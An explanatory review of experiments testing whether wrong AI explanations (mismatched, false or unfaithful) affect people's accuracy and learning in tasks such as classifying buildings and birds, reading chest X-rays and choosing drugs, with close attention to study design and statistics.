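# Does an AI's explanation help people learn or perform better when the explanation is wrong?

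## What counts as a wrong explanation, and how is its effect tested?

Many AI systems advise a person who makes the final decision. A program suggests pneumonia from a chest X-ray, and a doctor agrees or disagrees. An app names the bird in a photograph, and a volunteer who records wildlife accepts the name or keeps looking. Developers increasingly attach reasons to these answers, and language models can produce reasons in fluent prose at almost no cost. Explainable AI, the research field that develops and evaluates these reasons, grew out of the hope that people who can see the reasons for an answer will notice when the answer is wrong.

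The reasons can be wrong, though, even when the answer is right. A fairly small number of experiments compare what people do, and what they know afterwards, when they get right reasons, wrong reasons or none. The results depend a good deal on what the researchers counted as wrong and which groups they compared.

*Advice* is the answer that the AI recommends. An *explanation* is whatever the AI shows to support that answer, such as a few sentences of reasons, a highlighted part of an image or a set of similar cases. *Don't be Fooled* (Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues, 2024) separated the two in a task where participants classified photographs of buildings as Art Deco, Art Nouveau or Georgian. For a building that the AI correctly labelled Georgian, one group read that the symmetrical facade, evenly spaced sash windows and central doorway with classical columns were typical of the style. Another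 group saw the same label but read that it was based on strong vertical lines and an emphasis on geometric forms. According to the descriptions that every participant received at the start, strong vertical lines are a mark of Art Deco. The second group therefore received a *mismatched explanation*, meaning a wrong explanation for a right answer.

Even this clear example is only partly wrong. The same text also mentioned symmetrical windows and plain brickwork. The study's own description of Georgian buildings includes symmetry and brick, so someone who remembered only those details would have learned something true.

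### False, ill-fitting and unfaithful explanations

The simplest kind of wrong explanation contains a false statement about the world. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, studied an AI that identifies birds and describes them in a sentence. It correctly identified a Cerulean Warbler, but its description included a grey head, which the species does not have. The researchers checked such descriptions against a published bird guide and counted an explanation as incorrect if it contained any factual error. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, instead had three radiologists rate, on a seven-point scale, how much of the clinical information in each explanation of a chest X-ray was correct.

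An explanation can also be wrong because it doesn't fit the advice, even if everything in it is true. Morrison and colleagues showed some participants three similar photographs instead of a sentence. For a correctly identified Nashville Warbler, the photographs were of a Painted Bunting, a Yellow-breasted Chat and an American Redstart. Photographs of those birds give no reason to identify the bird as a Nashville Warbler. Spitzer and colleagues likewise defined an incorrect explanation as one that does not cohere with the advice, regardless of what the building in the photograph really is.

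Under that definition, an explanation can count as incorrect even when it points to the right answer. In one case, the AI mistook a Tennessee Warbler for an Orange-crowned Warbler, but all three of its example pictures showed Tennessee Warblers. Morrison and colleagues classed the explanation as incorrect because it did not match the prediction, although the pictures could have helped a birdwatcher identify the bird.

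An explanation can also be wrong by being unfaithful. A *faithful explanation* reports what actually drove the AI's output, whether or not that reasoning is sound. Suppose the building classifier did choose "Georgian" because of strong vertical lines. The sentence about vertical lines would then be a faithful account of bad reasoning, and the paragraph about sash windows would be unfaithful, even though what it says about architecture is true. The sash-window paragraph would still be more useful to a student preparing for an exam, but an engineer deciding whether to deploy the classifier needs to know that it relied on vertical lines. Kayser and colleagues therefore separate factual correctness from faithfulness, and both from plausibility, which is how convincing people find the explanation.

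*Wrong explanation* is the general term for all of these. Much of the apparent disagreement between experiments probably arises because researchers have tested different kinds of wrong explanation. The building study tested poor fit, the X-ray study tested factual correctness, and *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested faithfulness. Baer and colleagues simulated both the data and the classifier, so the feature that defined each class was also the feature that the "AI" used. A highlight in the wrong place was therefore both unfaithful to the model and wrong about the data. With a real system, these two errors may not occur together.

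### Four combinations of advice and explanation

An AI's advice and its explanation can each be right or wrong, so there are four possible combinations, each with its own gains and losses for the user.

| | Advice is right | Advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation is accurate | Good grounds for accepting the answer, and perhaps a rule worth keeping. The price is reading time. | A plausible case for a false answer. The reader may give up a right answer and remember the example under the wrong name. |
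| Explanation is inaccurate or does not fit | The reader may reject a right answer, or accept it and keep a false rule. | The flaw may give the error away. A reader who misses it may keep both a false answer and a false rule. |

Kayser and colleagues named the four combinations of correct or incorrect AI advice with good or poor explanations, and found a chest X-ray example of each. Accurate reasons for correctly identified pneumonia were "convincing". Poor reasons for correctly identified aspiration (inhaled material in the lungs) were "confusing", and doctors did worse with them than with the AI's answer alone. When the AI wrongly suggested atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, its poor explanation was "revealing" and helped doctors catch the mistake. Highly rated reasons for a wrong suggestion of bleeding in the lungs were "misleading". Participants also took longer with a written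 explanation, at 42.8 seconds per X-ray compared with 36.0 seconds without one.

An explanation can be accurate even when the AI's answer is wrong. Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues give an example in *Imperfect Natural Language Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making*. The AI wrongly labelled a photographed bird an American Goldfinch and described a small yellow bird with black and white wings and a small beak. The researchers scored the explanation as correct because it accurately described a goldfinch, the species the AI had named. For the user, however, it is a *misleading explanation*, a plausible explanation that supports a wrong answer, so it counts as a wrong explanation in the broad sense.

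The labels can therefore confuse a reader who compares papers. A "correct explanation" of a wrong answer is often the most dangerous item in an experiment. The line between accurate and inaccurate can also be relative. Kayser and colleagues split their explanations at the median rating, so those in the upper half were rated higher than the rest but weren't necessarily true.

### Performance with the AI and learning from it

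Some of the losses in the grid appear immediately, and others appear only after the AI's help is removed. *Aided performance* is accuracy while the AI's help is on the screen. *Learning* is the change in accuracy on new items that the person does without the AI. A person who copies a correct label scores well on aided performance even if the AI's reasons are bad. But if that person also absorbed a false rule about vertical lines, they will do worse on the next building, when there is no label to copy.

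Spitzer and colleagues measured both performance and learning. Participants classified six photographs of buildings by style on their own, then twelve with whatever help their group received, then six new ones on their own. The first and last sets each contained two buildings of every style. The first set showed whether the groups started at the same level. It also gave each person a baseline, which was needed to tell whether people given wrong explanations lost knowledge or only gained less than the others. A final test alone would have been enough to compare the randomly assigned groups.

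Most other designs measure only how people perform with the AI's help. Morrison and colleagues asked participants to name each bird before and after seeing the AI's answer and explanation. This procedure detects the clearest form of *over-reliance* (following the AI when it is wrong), in which someone switches from a right answer to a wrong one. It does not test how well the person will identify later birds without the AI. Asking for a first answer also changes the situation under study. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, cite earlier research in which people made the best decisions when they had to commit to an answer before seeing the recommendation. Such a design may therefore understate the effects on people who see the AI's answer straight away.

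Baer and colleagues measured something that fits neither category. Participants saw curves with highlighted stretches and predicted whether the AI would call each curve Class A or Class B. They practised on twenty curves with feedback and then did twenty without feedback, but the highlights stayed on the screen throughout. High scores therefore show that people understood the AI's rule and could apply it with the explanation in front of them, but not whether they could classify curves without that help.

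Testing whether people can predict an AI's answers can give different results from testing whether they make good decisions with its help. Buçinca and colleagues showed people plates of food and explained a simulated AI's judgments about fat content, either with pictures of similar plates or with a list of recognised ingredients. People who had to predict the AI's answer trusted the version with pictures more. People who had to judge the food themselves trusted the ingredient lists more, although they caught the AI's errors better with the pictures. The researchers suspect that the tasks differ in effort, because predicting the AI's answer from an explanation requires studying it, whereas people judging food can decide after a glance at the recommendation.

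### Which groups to compare

Spitzer and colleagues assigned forty people to each of four groups to separate the effect of the AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. A *no-AI group* saw only the photographs, and an *advice-only group* also saw the AI's label. A third group saw the label with a correct explanation, and a fourth saw it with a wrong one.

| Comparison | What differs | What remains unclear |
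|---|---|---|
| Advice only and no AI | The answer | Whether reasons would add anything |
| Correct explanation and advice only | Right reasons, and extra material to read | Whether the content matters or the mere presence of reasons |
| Wrong explanation and advice only | Wrong reasons, and extra material to read | The same |
| Wrong explanation and correct explanation | The quality of the reasons | Whether right reasons help or wrong ones harm |
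| Wrong explanation and no AI | The answer and the reasons together | How much each contributed |

The food experiment shows how large the mix-up in the last row can be. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' decision task answered 46% of questions correctly with no AI, 68% with advice only, and 74% with advice and explanations. A researcher who compared only the first and last conditions would have found a 28-point gain and might have credited it to the explanations, even though advice alone accounts for 22 of those points. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) compared the same three conditions using real datasets. They also found that advice tended to help, but found no conclusive evidence that explanations added to that benefit.

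Comparing people who get AI answers and explanations with people who get no AI help can hide the harm done by wrong explanations. Suppose right answers raise accuracy by 25 points and wrong explanations lower it by 10. The group given both will still beat the no-AI group by 15 points, and a careless reader will conclude that wrong explanations help people. When the answers are wrong too, that reader will make the opposite mistake and blame the explanations for harm that the answers alone might have caused. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with medical students that has this problem. According to *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence*, the trial's control group had no help from a language model.

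Comparing wrong explanations with correct ones is cleaner in one respect, because both groups have something to read, but it is also the easiest comparison to over-interpret. If people given correct explanations do better than the advice-only group, and people given wrong ones do no better or worse than that group, the two explained groups differ, but the wrong explanations have done no harm compared with advice alone. Showing harm therefore requires an advice-only group. The X-ray study included one but had no group without AI, so Kayser and colleagues could test whether adding reasons improved on the bare suggestion, but not whether the doctors would have done better alone.

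Researchers must also decide what varies between people and what varies within one person's session. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants checked factual claims with AI help. Each person saw only one type of explanation, or none, but received both correct and incorrect advice, given with either high or low certainty. Including incorrect advice makes sense because people can't over-rely on an AI that is never wrong. Kayser and colleagues instead put every participant through all four conditions, with twenty X-rays in each. This allows comparisons of the same doctor across conditions, but a doctor's impression from one condition may affect their responses in the next. The researchers told participants that they were working with four different AI models, although all four conditions used the same classifier.

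### Comparing effects across right and wrong advice

Studies of this question often report p-values and 95% confidence intervals. A *p-value* is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the true difference were zero. A *95% confidence interval* is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95% of repetitions of the study. Comparing every pair among four groups takes six tests, and each one adds a chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist, so researchers often correct for the number of tests.

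Comparing the p-values of two effects is a common mistake when the question is whether the effects differ. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed right advice 69.9% of the time without an explanation and 74.6% with one (p = .007). They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one (p = .515). These p-values don't show that explanations helped people recognise good advice and had no effect when the advice was bad. Fewer overrides mean more agreement with the AI, so agreement rose in both cases, though the increase was smaller and less certain when the advice was wrong. A direct test found no significant difference between the two increases (p = .387). The data are consistent with explanations making people slightly more likely to agree with the AI, whether its advice was right or wrong.

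*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) tested the same question differently, by asking each participant for an answer after the advice and again after the explanation. Accuracy stayed at 33.67% on items with wrong advice and fell from 64.81% to 62.04% on items with right advice. The test of whether the explanation's effect depended on whether the advice was right gave an odds ratio of 0.83 (confidence interval 0.37 to 1.86), where 1 would mean no dependence. The interval is wide enough to include a sizeable effect in either direction. The staged design has the advantage of holding the person and the item constant, but people who have just committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it, which would shrink any effect of the explanation.

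### How researchers make explanations wrong

The way researchers produce wrong explanations determines what else changes along with accuracy. Spitzer and colleagues had GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, write both the correct and the wrong explanations. For the correct ones, they told the model to support a human in classifying buildings and to justify its decision in two or three sentences. For the wrong ones, they told it that they wanted to study how false explanations mislead users, and asked for reasons that used real elements of the image but did not match the label.

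The two Georgian texts that the team published are similar in length, at 41 and 42 words, but they differ in more than accuracy. The correct text repeats the word "Georgian" and mentions concrete features such as sash windows and a columned doorway, while the wrong text refers only to "this architectural style" and focuses on lines and forms. If people learn more from the correct version, the cause may be its accuracy, or it may be that the text links the style's name again to features anyone can find in the photograph. One pair of examples can't show how often this happened across the whole set, but it does show why researchers need to match explanations on more than word count. A longer text takes more time to read and may look more careful, readers can mistake smooth prose for competence, and an explanation that names the answer gives readers a second exposure to it.

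Morrison and colleagues controlled tone with fixed templates. An assertive explanation contained "definitely" or "clearly", a hesitant one contained "might be" or "appears to be", and a neutral one had neither. Every participant saw one of each in every cell of the grid, so confident wording could not be more common in one cell than in another. Kayser and colleagues did not control tone. Their model had learned to write from real radiology reports, including the hedging, and the researchers treated that wording as part of the explanation. This is closer to clinical practice, but no one can tell how much of an effect came from the medical content and how much from the confidence of the phrasing.

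Heatmaps, which colour the parts of the input that supposedly mattered most, allow tighter control. Baer and colleagues generated 200-point curves from random wiggles plus one meaningful 30-point peak or valley. The wiggles contained bumps of similar size, so participants needed the heatmap to know where to look. To make an explanation worse, the researchers slid the highlight sideways until it overlapped the meaningful stretch by 85%, 70% or 55%, keeping colour, smoothness and visual noise the same. Of all the methods here, this one comes closest to changing only correctness, but the task doesn't resemble any real job.

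Some explanations list features and how much each contributed to the AI's output. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that recommends insulin doses and shows clinicians the ten features that mattered most to each recommendation. An experimenter could make such a list wrong by shuffling the contributions among the features. The list would keep its format and length but credit the wrong features. Shuffling can also produce a sensible list by accident, so someone who knows the subject would have to check the results.

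The last option is to collect mistakes that a real system makes on its own. Morrison and colleagues ran their bird model on 1,864 photographs, sorted a subset of the explanations by hand, dropped the cases they could not agree on, and kept ten examples for each cell of the grid and each type of explanation. Natural errors are the ones users will meet, but they also tend to occur on harder cases. Kayser and colleagues found that wrong advice on X-rays usually came with much less accurate explanations, so a simple comparison of good and bad explanations would partly have compared easy images with hard ones. They selected 80 of 160 annotated cases to spread the ratings evenly and used a statistical model that accounted for the difficulty of each image.

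### Error rates, chance, floors and ceilings

Researchers choose how often the AI errs in an experiment, and that choice shapes what participants expect. In the building study, the advice was always right, but people in the wrong-explanation group received twelve wrong explanations in a row. Spitzer and colleagues list this as a limitation, since real systems mix good explanations with bad. It could distort the results in either direction. People who see only wrong explanations might learn a false rule more thoroughly than people who see them occasionally. They might also be more likely to notice the errors, particularly in this study, where participants could reopen the correct descriptions of the styles at any time during the task.

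Mixed designs are also artificial. Morrison and colleagues gave each person three birds from every cell of the design, so the AI was wrong on six birds out of twelve, although the same model had been right on 1,609 of the 1,864 photographs (about 86%). Someone who sees the AI err on half the birds has good reason to become suspicious, and that suspicion may protect them from explanations that would fool a user of the real system. Kayser and colleagues set their AI's accuracy at 70% to get enough errors to study without making the AI look hopeless.

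Scores need to be compared with what people would get by guessing. On average, guessing gets 33.3% of buildings right, because there are three styles to choose from, and 50% of curves, because there are two equally common classes. A group that scores 55% has therefore learned a fair amount about buildings but almost nothing about curves. Short tests also make scores noisier. The building tests have only six photographs each, so one answer changes a person's score by almost 17 percentage points.

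A *floor effect* occurs when scores are already near chance, so a worse explanation can't lower them much. In Baer and colleagues' study, many people shown the most displaced heatmaps scored around 50%, so the lack of a further drop is weak evidence that the worst explanations were as good as the merely bad ones. A *ceiling effect* is the same problem at the top of the scale. In the building study, anyone who copied the AI's label while the help was on the screen could score 100%. The advice-only group already scored about 88%, so correct explanations could add at most about 12 points. The highest achievable score can also be below 100%. In some of the simulated curves, random wiggles partly hide the peak or valley, and a person who applies the rule perfectly may still get those curves wrong.

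## Does a wrong explanation do harm when the AI's answer is right?

It can, but the harm found so far varies with the task and the kind of explanation. Novice birdwatchers rejected right answers much more often when the supporting photographs showed the wrong birds, but factual errors in a written explanation barely changed how often they accepted the answer. Wrong written explanations did do harm in a study of logic puzzles, though it had only 22 participants. In a study of chest X-rays, the effect depended on the format of the explanation. Most of this evidence compares wrong explanations with right ones. Only the X-ray study and a small study of insulin dosing also showed people the AI's answer without an explanation, so the claim that a wrong explanation is worse than none rests on those two studies.

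### Turning down a right answer

In the bird study, Morrison and colleagues used a short quiz to sort 136 participants into 83 experts and 53 novices. About half of each group saw a sentence with each AI answer, and the rest saw three photographs. Everyone named the bird before seeing the AI's answer, so the researchers could count how often people switched when they were wrong and the AI was right.

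Among novices who saw photographs, the switching rate was 26 percentage points higher when the photographs fitted the answer than when they didn't (p = .01). The gap was 16 points for experts (p = .10), which is suggestive at best, and 3 points for novices who read sentences (p = .68).

When the advice was right and the photographs were wrong, the photographs were inconsistent in 90% of cases. This may explain the difference between formats, because a novice can see that three birds look different without knowing their species, but wouldn't notice that a sentence wrongly gives a Cerulean Warbler a grey head. However, the researchers warn against comparing the two formats directly because they contain different information and go wrong in different ways.

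The accuracy figures are harder to interpret because they combine equal numbers of birds the AI got right and birds it got wrong.

| Novices' accuracy | Sentences | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the AI's answer, all birds | 6.3% | 8.3% |
| With the AI, correct explanations | 48.8% | 49.3% |
| With the AI, wrong explanations | 42.9% | 36.7% |

In the photograph group, the drop in switching can account for the whole drop in accuracy. Switching fell by 26 points on the half of the birds with right advice, which should lower overall accuracy by about 13 points, and it fell by 12.7. In the sentence group, a 3-point drop in switching explains only about 1.5 of the 6 points lost, and it isn't clear what caused the rest. Morrison and colleagues tested whether experts outperformed novices, but they report no test or confidence interval for the gaps between correct and wrong explanations.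 Baer and colleagues later summarised the study as showing that incorrect explanations reduced accuracy, particularly for non-experts. The averages are consistent with that summary, but the drop in switching is better supported, and the evidence for it comes mainly from the photograph group.

Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues (2025), in *Imperfections of XAI*, reanalysed data from the same 136 people, using a model that accounts for each person answering many items. Correct explanations still made people, especially novices, more likely to switch to right advice (p < .001), but they found no direct effect of explanation correctness on overall accuracy. This is probably because correct explanations also made people more likely to abandon a right answer of their own when the AI was wrong (p = .001). Right and wrong advice were equally common in the experiment, so the two effects worked against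 each other. The bird model normally errs much less often, and at its usual error rate, people's rejection of right advice would probably matter more.

This re-analysis makes the original finding more credible, but it isn't a replication, since it adds no new participants.

### Written reasons in logic puzzles

The logic-puzzle study suggests that written reasons can also discourage people from accepting a right answer. In *Explanations considered harmful*, Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues gave 19 puzzles to 22 master's students in artificial intelligence, along with answers and reasons from a simulated version of ChatGPT. The AI was right on 13 puzzles, with sound reasons for seven and, for the other six, reasons that supported the answer but were irrelevant to the puzzle. In one puzzle, the AI correctly picked "flowers" as the odd word out, but its reason was that the other words were colours,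 when they were names of flowers.

Students scored significantly higher when the AI's right answers came with sound reasons than when they came with misleading ones (p < .001). The reported common-language effect size is 0.79, meaning that a randomly drawn score from the first condition would be higher than one from the second about 79% of the time. That difference is large, but the estimate is rough because each student's score is based on only six or seven puzzles per condition.

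The design has other weaknesses. The two conditions used different puzzles, which could explain some of the gap. Cabitza and colleagues reply that the puzzles with misleading reasons were the easier ones, in which case the study would understate the harm. They analysed the two sets of scores as if they came from separate people, although every student contributed to both. The study also had no advice-only group. The AI's help still improved decisions overall whether its reasons were sound or misleading, so the students seem to have lost only part of the benefit of a right answer.

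It's less clear why they lost it. Cabitza and colleagues use "XAI halo effect" to mean that bad reasons make people distrust good advice. But they also suggest that the students were so satisfied with the reasons that they didn't check the answer. That can't explain the errors by itself, because a student who accepted every answer in these puzzles would have been right every time. Some students may have spotted the bad reason and rejected the answer along with it. Others may have believed the reason, applied it to the four options themselves and chosen a different one.

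### Chest X-rays, cell by cell

Kayser and colleagues recruited 85 doctors and medical students, most of whom were not specialist radiologists. The AI's suggestion appeared either alone or with a heatmap, a written explanation or both. Averaged over all the X-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between these four conditions. Differences appeared when the researchers separated right from wrong advice and better from worse explanations.

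An explanation counts as correct here if the radiologists' rating of its clinical accuracy was in the upper half. An explanation can be rated that highly because its statements about the case are true, even if it supports the wrong diagnosis.

| | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Right advice, better explanation ("convincing") | Participants were more likely than in any other cell to call a finding definitely rather than maybe present (p < .01) |
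| Right advice, worse explanation ("confusing") | Accuracy with text was 6.6 points higher than with heatmaps and 5.7 points higher than with both (p < .05 for each) |
| Wrong advice, worse explanation ("revealing") | Among people who rightly disagreed with the AI, worse heatmaps got higher ratings for usefulness |
| Wrong advice, better explanation ("misleading") | With text, people were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than with no explanation (p < .05) |

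Doctors did well with poor text in the "confusing" cell, which contains the mismatched explanations, probably because text made people agree with the AI more often in general. They agreed 67.3% of the time with text, compared with an average of 63.8% for the other explanation types. Extra agreement raises accuracy when the AI is right and lowers it when the AI is wrong, as it did in the "misleading" cell. So the doctors who did well hadn't necessarily noticed that the text was poor, and may just have been less inclined to reject the AI's suggestion.

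To compare explanations with the suggestion alone, Kayser and colleagues pooled the "confusing" cases, where right advice came with a poor explanation, and the "misleading" cases, where wrong advice came with a good one. In these cases, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points (p < .05), and heatmaps with text lowered it by 3.9 points (p = .06). Text alone had no such effect. This is the best evidence that an explanation can be worse than none, but it combines people who rejected right advice with people who accepted wrong advice. The baseline is also imperfect. X-rays shown without an explanation had no explanation rating, so the researchers sorted them by the average rating of the explanations used in the other conditions.

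In the other two conditions, where good explanations came with right advice and poor ones with wrong advice, combining a heatmap with text helped. The paper reports the gain over the suggestion alone as 4.3 points in one passage and 6.3 points in another. The gain remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests, but some of the other effects did not.

### Shuffled reasons for insulin doses

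The 2026 insulin study is a new experiment rather than a re-analysis, but it is very small. He et al. asked eight hospital clinicians, four junior and four more senior, to choose insulin doses for patients with type 2 diabetes, and compared each choice with a dose agreed by three specialists. In the main part, which used 40 cases and the system's real explanations, the average error was 1.14 units without AI, 1.01 with the AI's dose, and 0.89 with the dose and an explanation. The improvement from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

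For ten cases, He and colleagues replaced the real explanations with shuffled ones without telling the clinicians. Experts had first checked that no item in the shuffled explanations was medically plausible. They reported that the benefit of the explanations was "weakened and even reversed", and that junior clinicians were especially likely to do worse.

This result doesn't show that the faulty explanations led to worse doses, because the outcome was a score that combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. A doctor who chose the same dose but felt less sure of it after reading nonsense could lose points. Feeling less sure might be a reasonable reaction to a system that has just given an absurd reason, and it would do the patient no harm. He and colleagues also give no significance test for the faulty explanations, and every clinician went through the stages in the same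 order. The result is a good reason to run a larger study with dose error as the main outcome.

Confidence changed less in the logic puzzles. Students were somewhat less confident after misleading explanations, but the difference was not significant (p = .086). Cabitza and colleagues take this as evidence that the students didn't notice anything wrong. The result is also compatible with a moderate drop in confidence that a study of 22 people was too small to establish.

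The bird and puzzle experiments, published in 2023 and 2024, have not yet been repeated with new participants. The most similar recent work is the building study, which used new participants and a new task. According to Baer and colleagues, it found that wrong explanations impaired both people's performance with the AI's help and their later work without it.

### The immediate cost and the later one

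A mismatched explanation can lower accuracy on the current item or on later ones. It can lower accuracy on the current item by leading someone to reject the AI's correct answer, which makes them wrong if only one answer is right. How often this can happen depends on how much the person needs the AI. Experts in the bird study named nearly half the birds correctly before seeing any advice, so they didn't need the AI for those birds, while novices needed it for almost every bird.

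A wrong explanation can do harm later by lowering the user's trust in the AI. Suppose an AI is right 85% of the time and a user working alone is right 40% of the time. If she always follows the AI, she scores 85%. If a few silly explanations lead her to ignore it on a random fifth of later items, she scores 76% on those later items, even if every later explanation is perfect. With an AI that is usually wrong, the same loss of trust would improve her score.

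None of these experiments directly measures whether a wrong explanation harms people's later decisions, and some were designed to keep that effect out. Morrison and colleagues showed the different kinds of explanation in random order. If a bad explanation made someone doubt the AI for the next few birds, that doubt would affect birds with good and bad explanations about equally and mostly disappear from the comparison. Kayser and colleagues told participants that each condition used a different AI so that impressions wouldn't carry over. Cabitza and colleagues put nine right answers at the start to build trust. These choices help isolate the immediate effect, but the total harm from wrong explanations could be larger than the studies report. A better test would give separate groups good or bad explanations for a while and then show everyone the same items with the AI's answer alone.

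Evidence on whether wrong explanations reduce trust is mixed. Baer and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations increased trust even when they were incorrect, and others in which nonsensical or low-quality explanations reduced it. Explanations can also change how accurate people think the AI is. Participants in the X-ray study judged the AI with heatmaps to be 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the same classifier produced the suggestions for both. That difference came from the format, so it doesn't show how much a wrong explanation reduces trust.

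### Why many people keep the answer anyway

Many users seem to take the answer and pay little attention to the reasons. Alufaisan and Marusich found that the AI's accuracy was the strongest predictor of how accurate people were with its help. People could tell to some extent when the AI was right, but explanations did not significantly affect that ability.

The novice birdwatchers scored about 49% with correct explanations, close to the AI's own 50%, and 43% with wrong ones. They could name only 6% of the birds alone, so they must have got most of that 43% by copying the AI. Copying was sensible because their own first guesses were rarely right, and doubting an explanation gave them little reason to prefer those guesses. Most also lacked the knowledge to check the explanations.

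Participants also have little need to evaluate the AI's reasons. They have to enter a species or judge a diagnosis, and the AI gives them that answer. Evaluating the reasons is extra work, and it rarely changes the outcome if the AI is usually right. Judging by response times, people in the X-ray study seem to have often skipped this work. They took longer when there was an explanation to read, but the time they took didn't differ significantly between right and wrong explanations. Someone checking each claim against the image would probably slow down at one that didn't fit. The logic puzzles may have been different because the students could work through the options themselves, so a bad reason had more opportunity to interfere with their own thinking.

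People probably ignore explanations even more outside the laboratory. Morrison and colleagues made participants click a button to reveal each explanation before they could continue, and Kayser and colleagues asked after every X-ray how useful the explanation had been, partly to encourage people to engage with it. Someone using a bird app on a walk can read the bird's name and skip the explanation. An unread explanation can't make anyone reject a right answer, so wrong explanations may do less immediate harm to casual users than in these experiments.

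## What does an explanation add when the AI's answer is wrong?

An explanation mostly makes a wrong answer harder to reject. The best evidence comes from an experiment in which medical students chose drugs with advice from GPT-4o. Explanations raised their accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the advice was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. The advice was right nearly three-quarters of the time, so the students gained on average. But most of the harm came when students started with the right answer and then changed it.

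### Medical students choosing drugs

In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) recruited 257 clinical-year students at a medical school in Wuhan, China. Each student worked through 15 cases from a bank of 817 exam questions, choosing between five drugs in each. GPT-4o got 73.4% of the 817 questions right. The students averaged 61.7% on ten similar questions beforehand, so on average they could gain from its advice.

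The researchers randomly assigned the students to four groups of 64 or 65. Two groups saw a single recommendation, such as "AI recommends medication B". The other two saw the AI's top two choices with a probability for each. One group in each pair also read an explanation. In one case, a 68-year-old man with a past heart attack had very high triglycerides (a type of blood fat), and the AI gave atorvastatin 70% and fenofibrate 30%. According to the explanation, which also covered his blood results, atorvastatin has proven benefits for high-risk patients, and fenofibrate could be added later if his triglycerides stayed high.

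Students divided 100 points among the five drugs before seeing the AI's advice and again afterwards. "Accuracy" here means the share of points a student finally gave the right drug in each case. Khanna and colleagues told the students that the AI was right more than 70% of the time, and paid them by a rule that rewarded honest probability estimates.

| | Advice only | Advice and explanation | Difference in points (95% confidence interval) |
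|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 (4.9 to 7.7) |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 (−8.0 to −1.8) |

A regression that accounted for repeated answers from the same student gave slightly smaller effects, +6.0 and −4.4 points. The interval for the loss ran from 0.3 to 8.6 points, so the harm is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

A student who always gave all 100 points to the AI's first choice would score 100% when it was right and 0% when it was wrong. Explanations moved students' scores towards both figures, as you'd expect if they simply made students more inclined to copy. Explanations also made students more certain, as measured by how concentrated their points were on a scale from 0.2 (spread evenly) to 1 (all on one drug). When the advice was wrong, explanations raised certainty from 0.840 to 0.886 while accuracy fell. Khanna and colleagues account for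 this with a model in which people treat a persuasive explanation as a sign that the answer is right.

### Giving up a right answer

The harm depended largely on whether the student had initially ranked the right drug first. When the student had done so and the AI was wrong, that drug ended up with 35.7% of the points after advice alone and 21.3% after advice with an explanation, a loss of 14.4 percentage points. When the student and the AI were both wrong, the loss was only 1.3 percentage points, because the right drug had almost no points to lose. The published averages imply that students had the right drug first in about three in ten of the wrong-advice cases, and that these cases account for more than four-fifths of the harm.

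The AI's wrong answer alone did a lot of harm here. When it came without reasons, students left barely a third of their points on the drug they had ranked first a few minutes earlier.

When the AI's advice was right, explanations mainly helped students who had started out wrong, raising their accuracy from 74.6% to 88.4%. Students who had started out right were already at 96.2% and gained almost nothing. But explanations also mislead students who started out right when the advice is wrong, and a student facing a hard case can't easily tell whether they are being corrected or misled. The re-analysis of the bird study found a similar trade-off.

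### Do stated probabilities help?

Khanna and colleagues found that when the advice was wrong, explanations lowered students' scores by 6.6 points in the probability format (p < .05) and by 3.1 points in the flat format (not significant). They had expected the probabilities to protect students, since "70% B" shows that B may be wrong. They suggest that a compelling explanation resolves the uncertainty that the probabilities convey.

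This result is weaker than it looks, because the researchers report no direct test of whether accuracy fell more in one format than the other. The standard errors are 2.4 and 2.1 points, so a gap of 3.5 points could easily be due to chance. Students who saw probabilities also started with higher accuracy, so theirs could fall further.

| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Advice only | Advice and explanation | Share of accuracy lost |
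|---|---|---|---|
| Flat recommendation | 10.4% | 7.3% | 30% |
| Two choices with probabilities | 18.2% | 11.6% | 36% |

The losses are proportionally similar. Students who saw probabilities and an explanation still did better when the advice was wrong than students who saw only a recommendation.

Their higher starting point may come mostly from the second drug named in the probability format, rather than from the numbers. When the AI's first choice was wrong, the second was presumably sometimes right. An explanation that gives reasons for choosing the first drug over the second, as in the atorvastatin case, could reduce that benefit. The numbers were not very informative. In the 52% of cases where GPT-4o's confidence passed the researchers' threshold, it was right 74.4% of the time, hardly more than its overall rate.

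### Competence and confidence

The researchers also split the students at the median by how accurate their initial answers were and, separately, by how confident they were in them. The last column below is the average of the two effects, weighted by the shares of right (0.73) and wrong (0.27) advice.

| Students' initial answers | Effect when AI right | Effect when AI wrong | Net effect |
|---|---|---|---|
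| More accurate, more confident | +5.0 | −5.9 | +2.1 |
| More accurate, less confident | +3.6 | −12.4 | −0.7 |
| Less accurate, more confident | +14.9 | −3.7 | +9.9 |
| Less accurate, less confident | +4.8 | −3.0 | +2.7 |

Khanna and colleagues call the second group "humble experts" and the third "overconfident novices", and conclude that explanations reward unjustified confidence. They propose giving explanations only to less competent doctors.

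The exploratory analysis is weak evidence that explanations hurt competent students more than others when the AI is wrong. The test of that difference was not significant (9.3 points, with a standard error of 6.3). Less competent students were also only 9% to 11% accurate, so their accuracy had little room to fall (a floor effect). The researchers judged competence from the same 15 cases that they used to measure the effect, so a student who happened to draw easy cases could count as competent.

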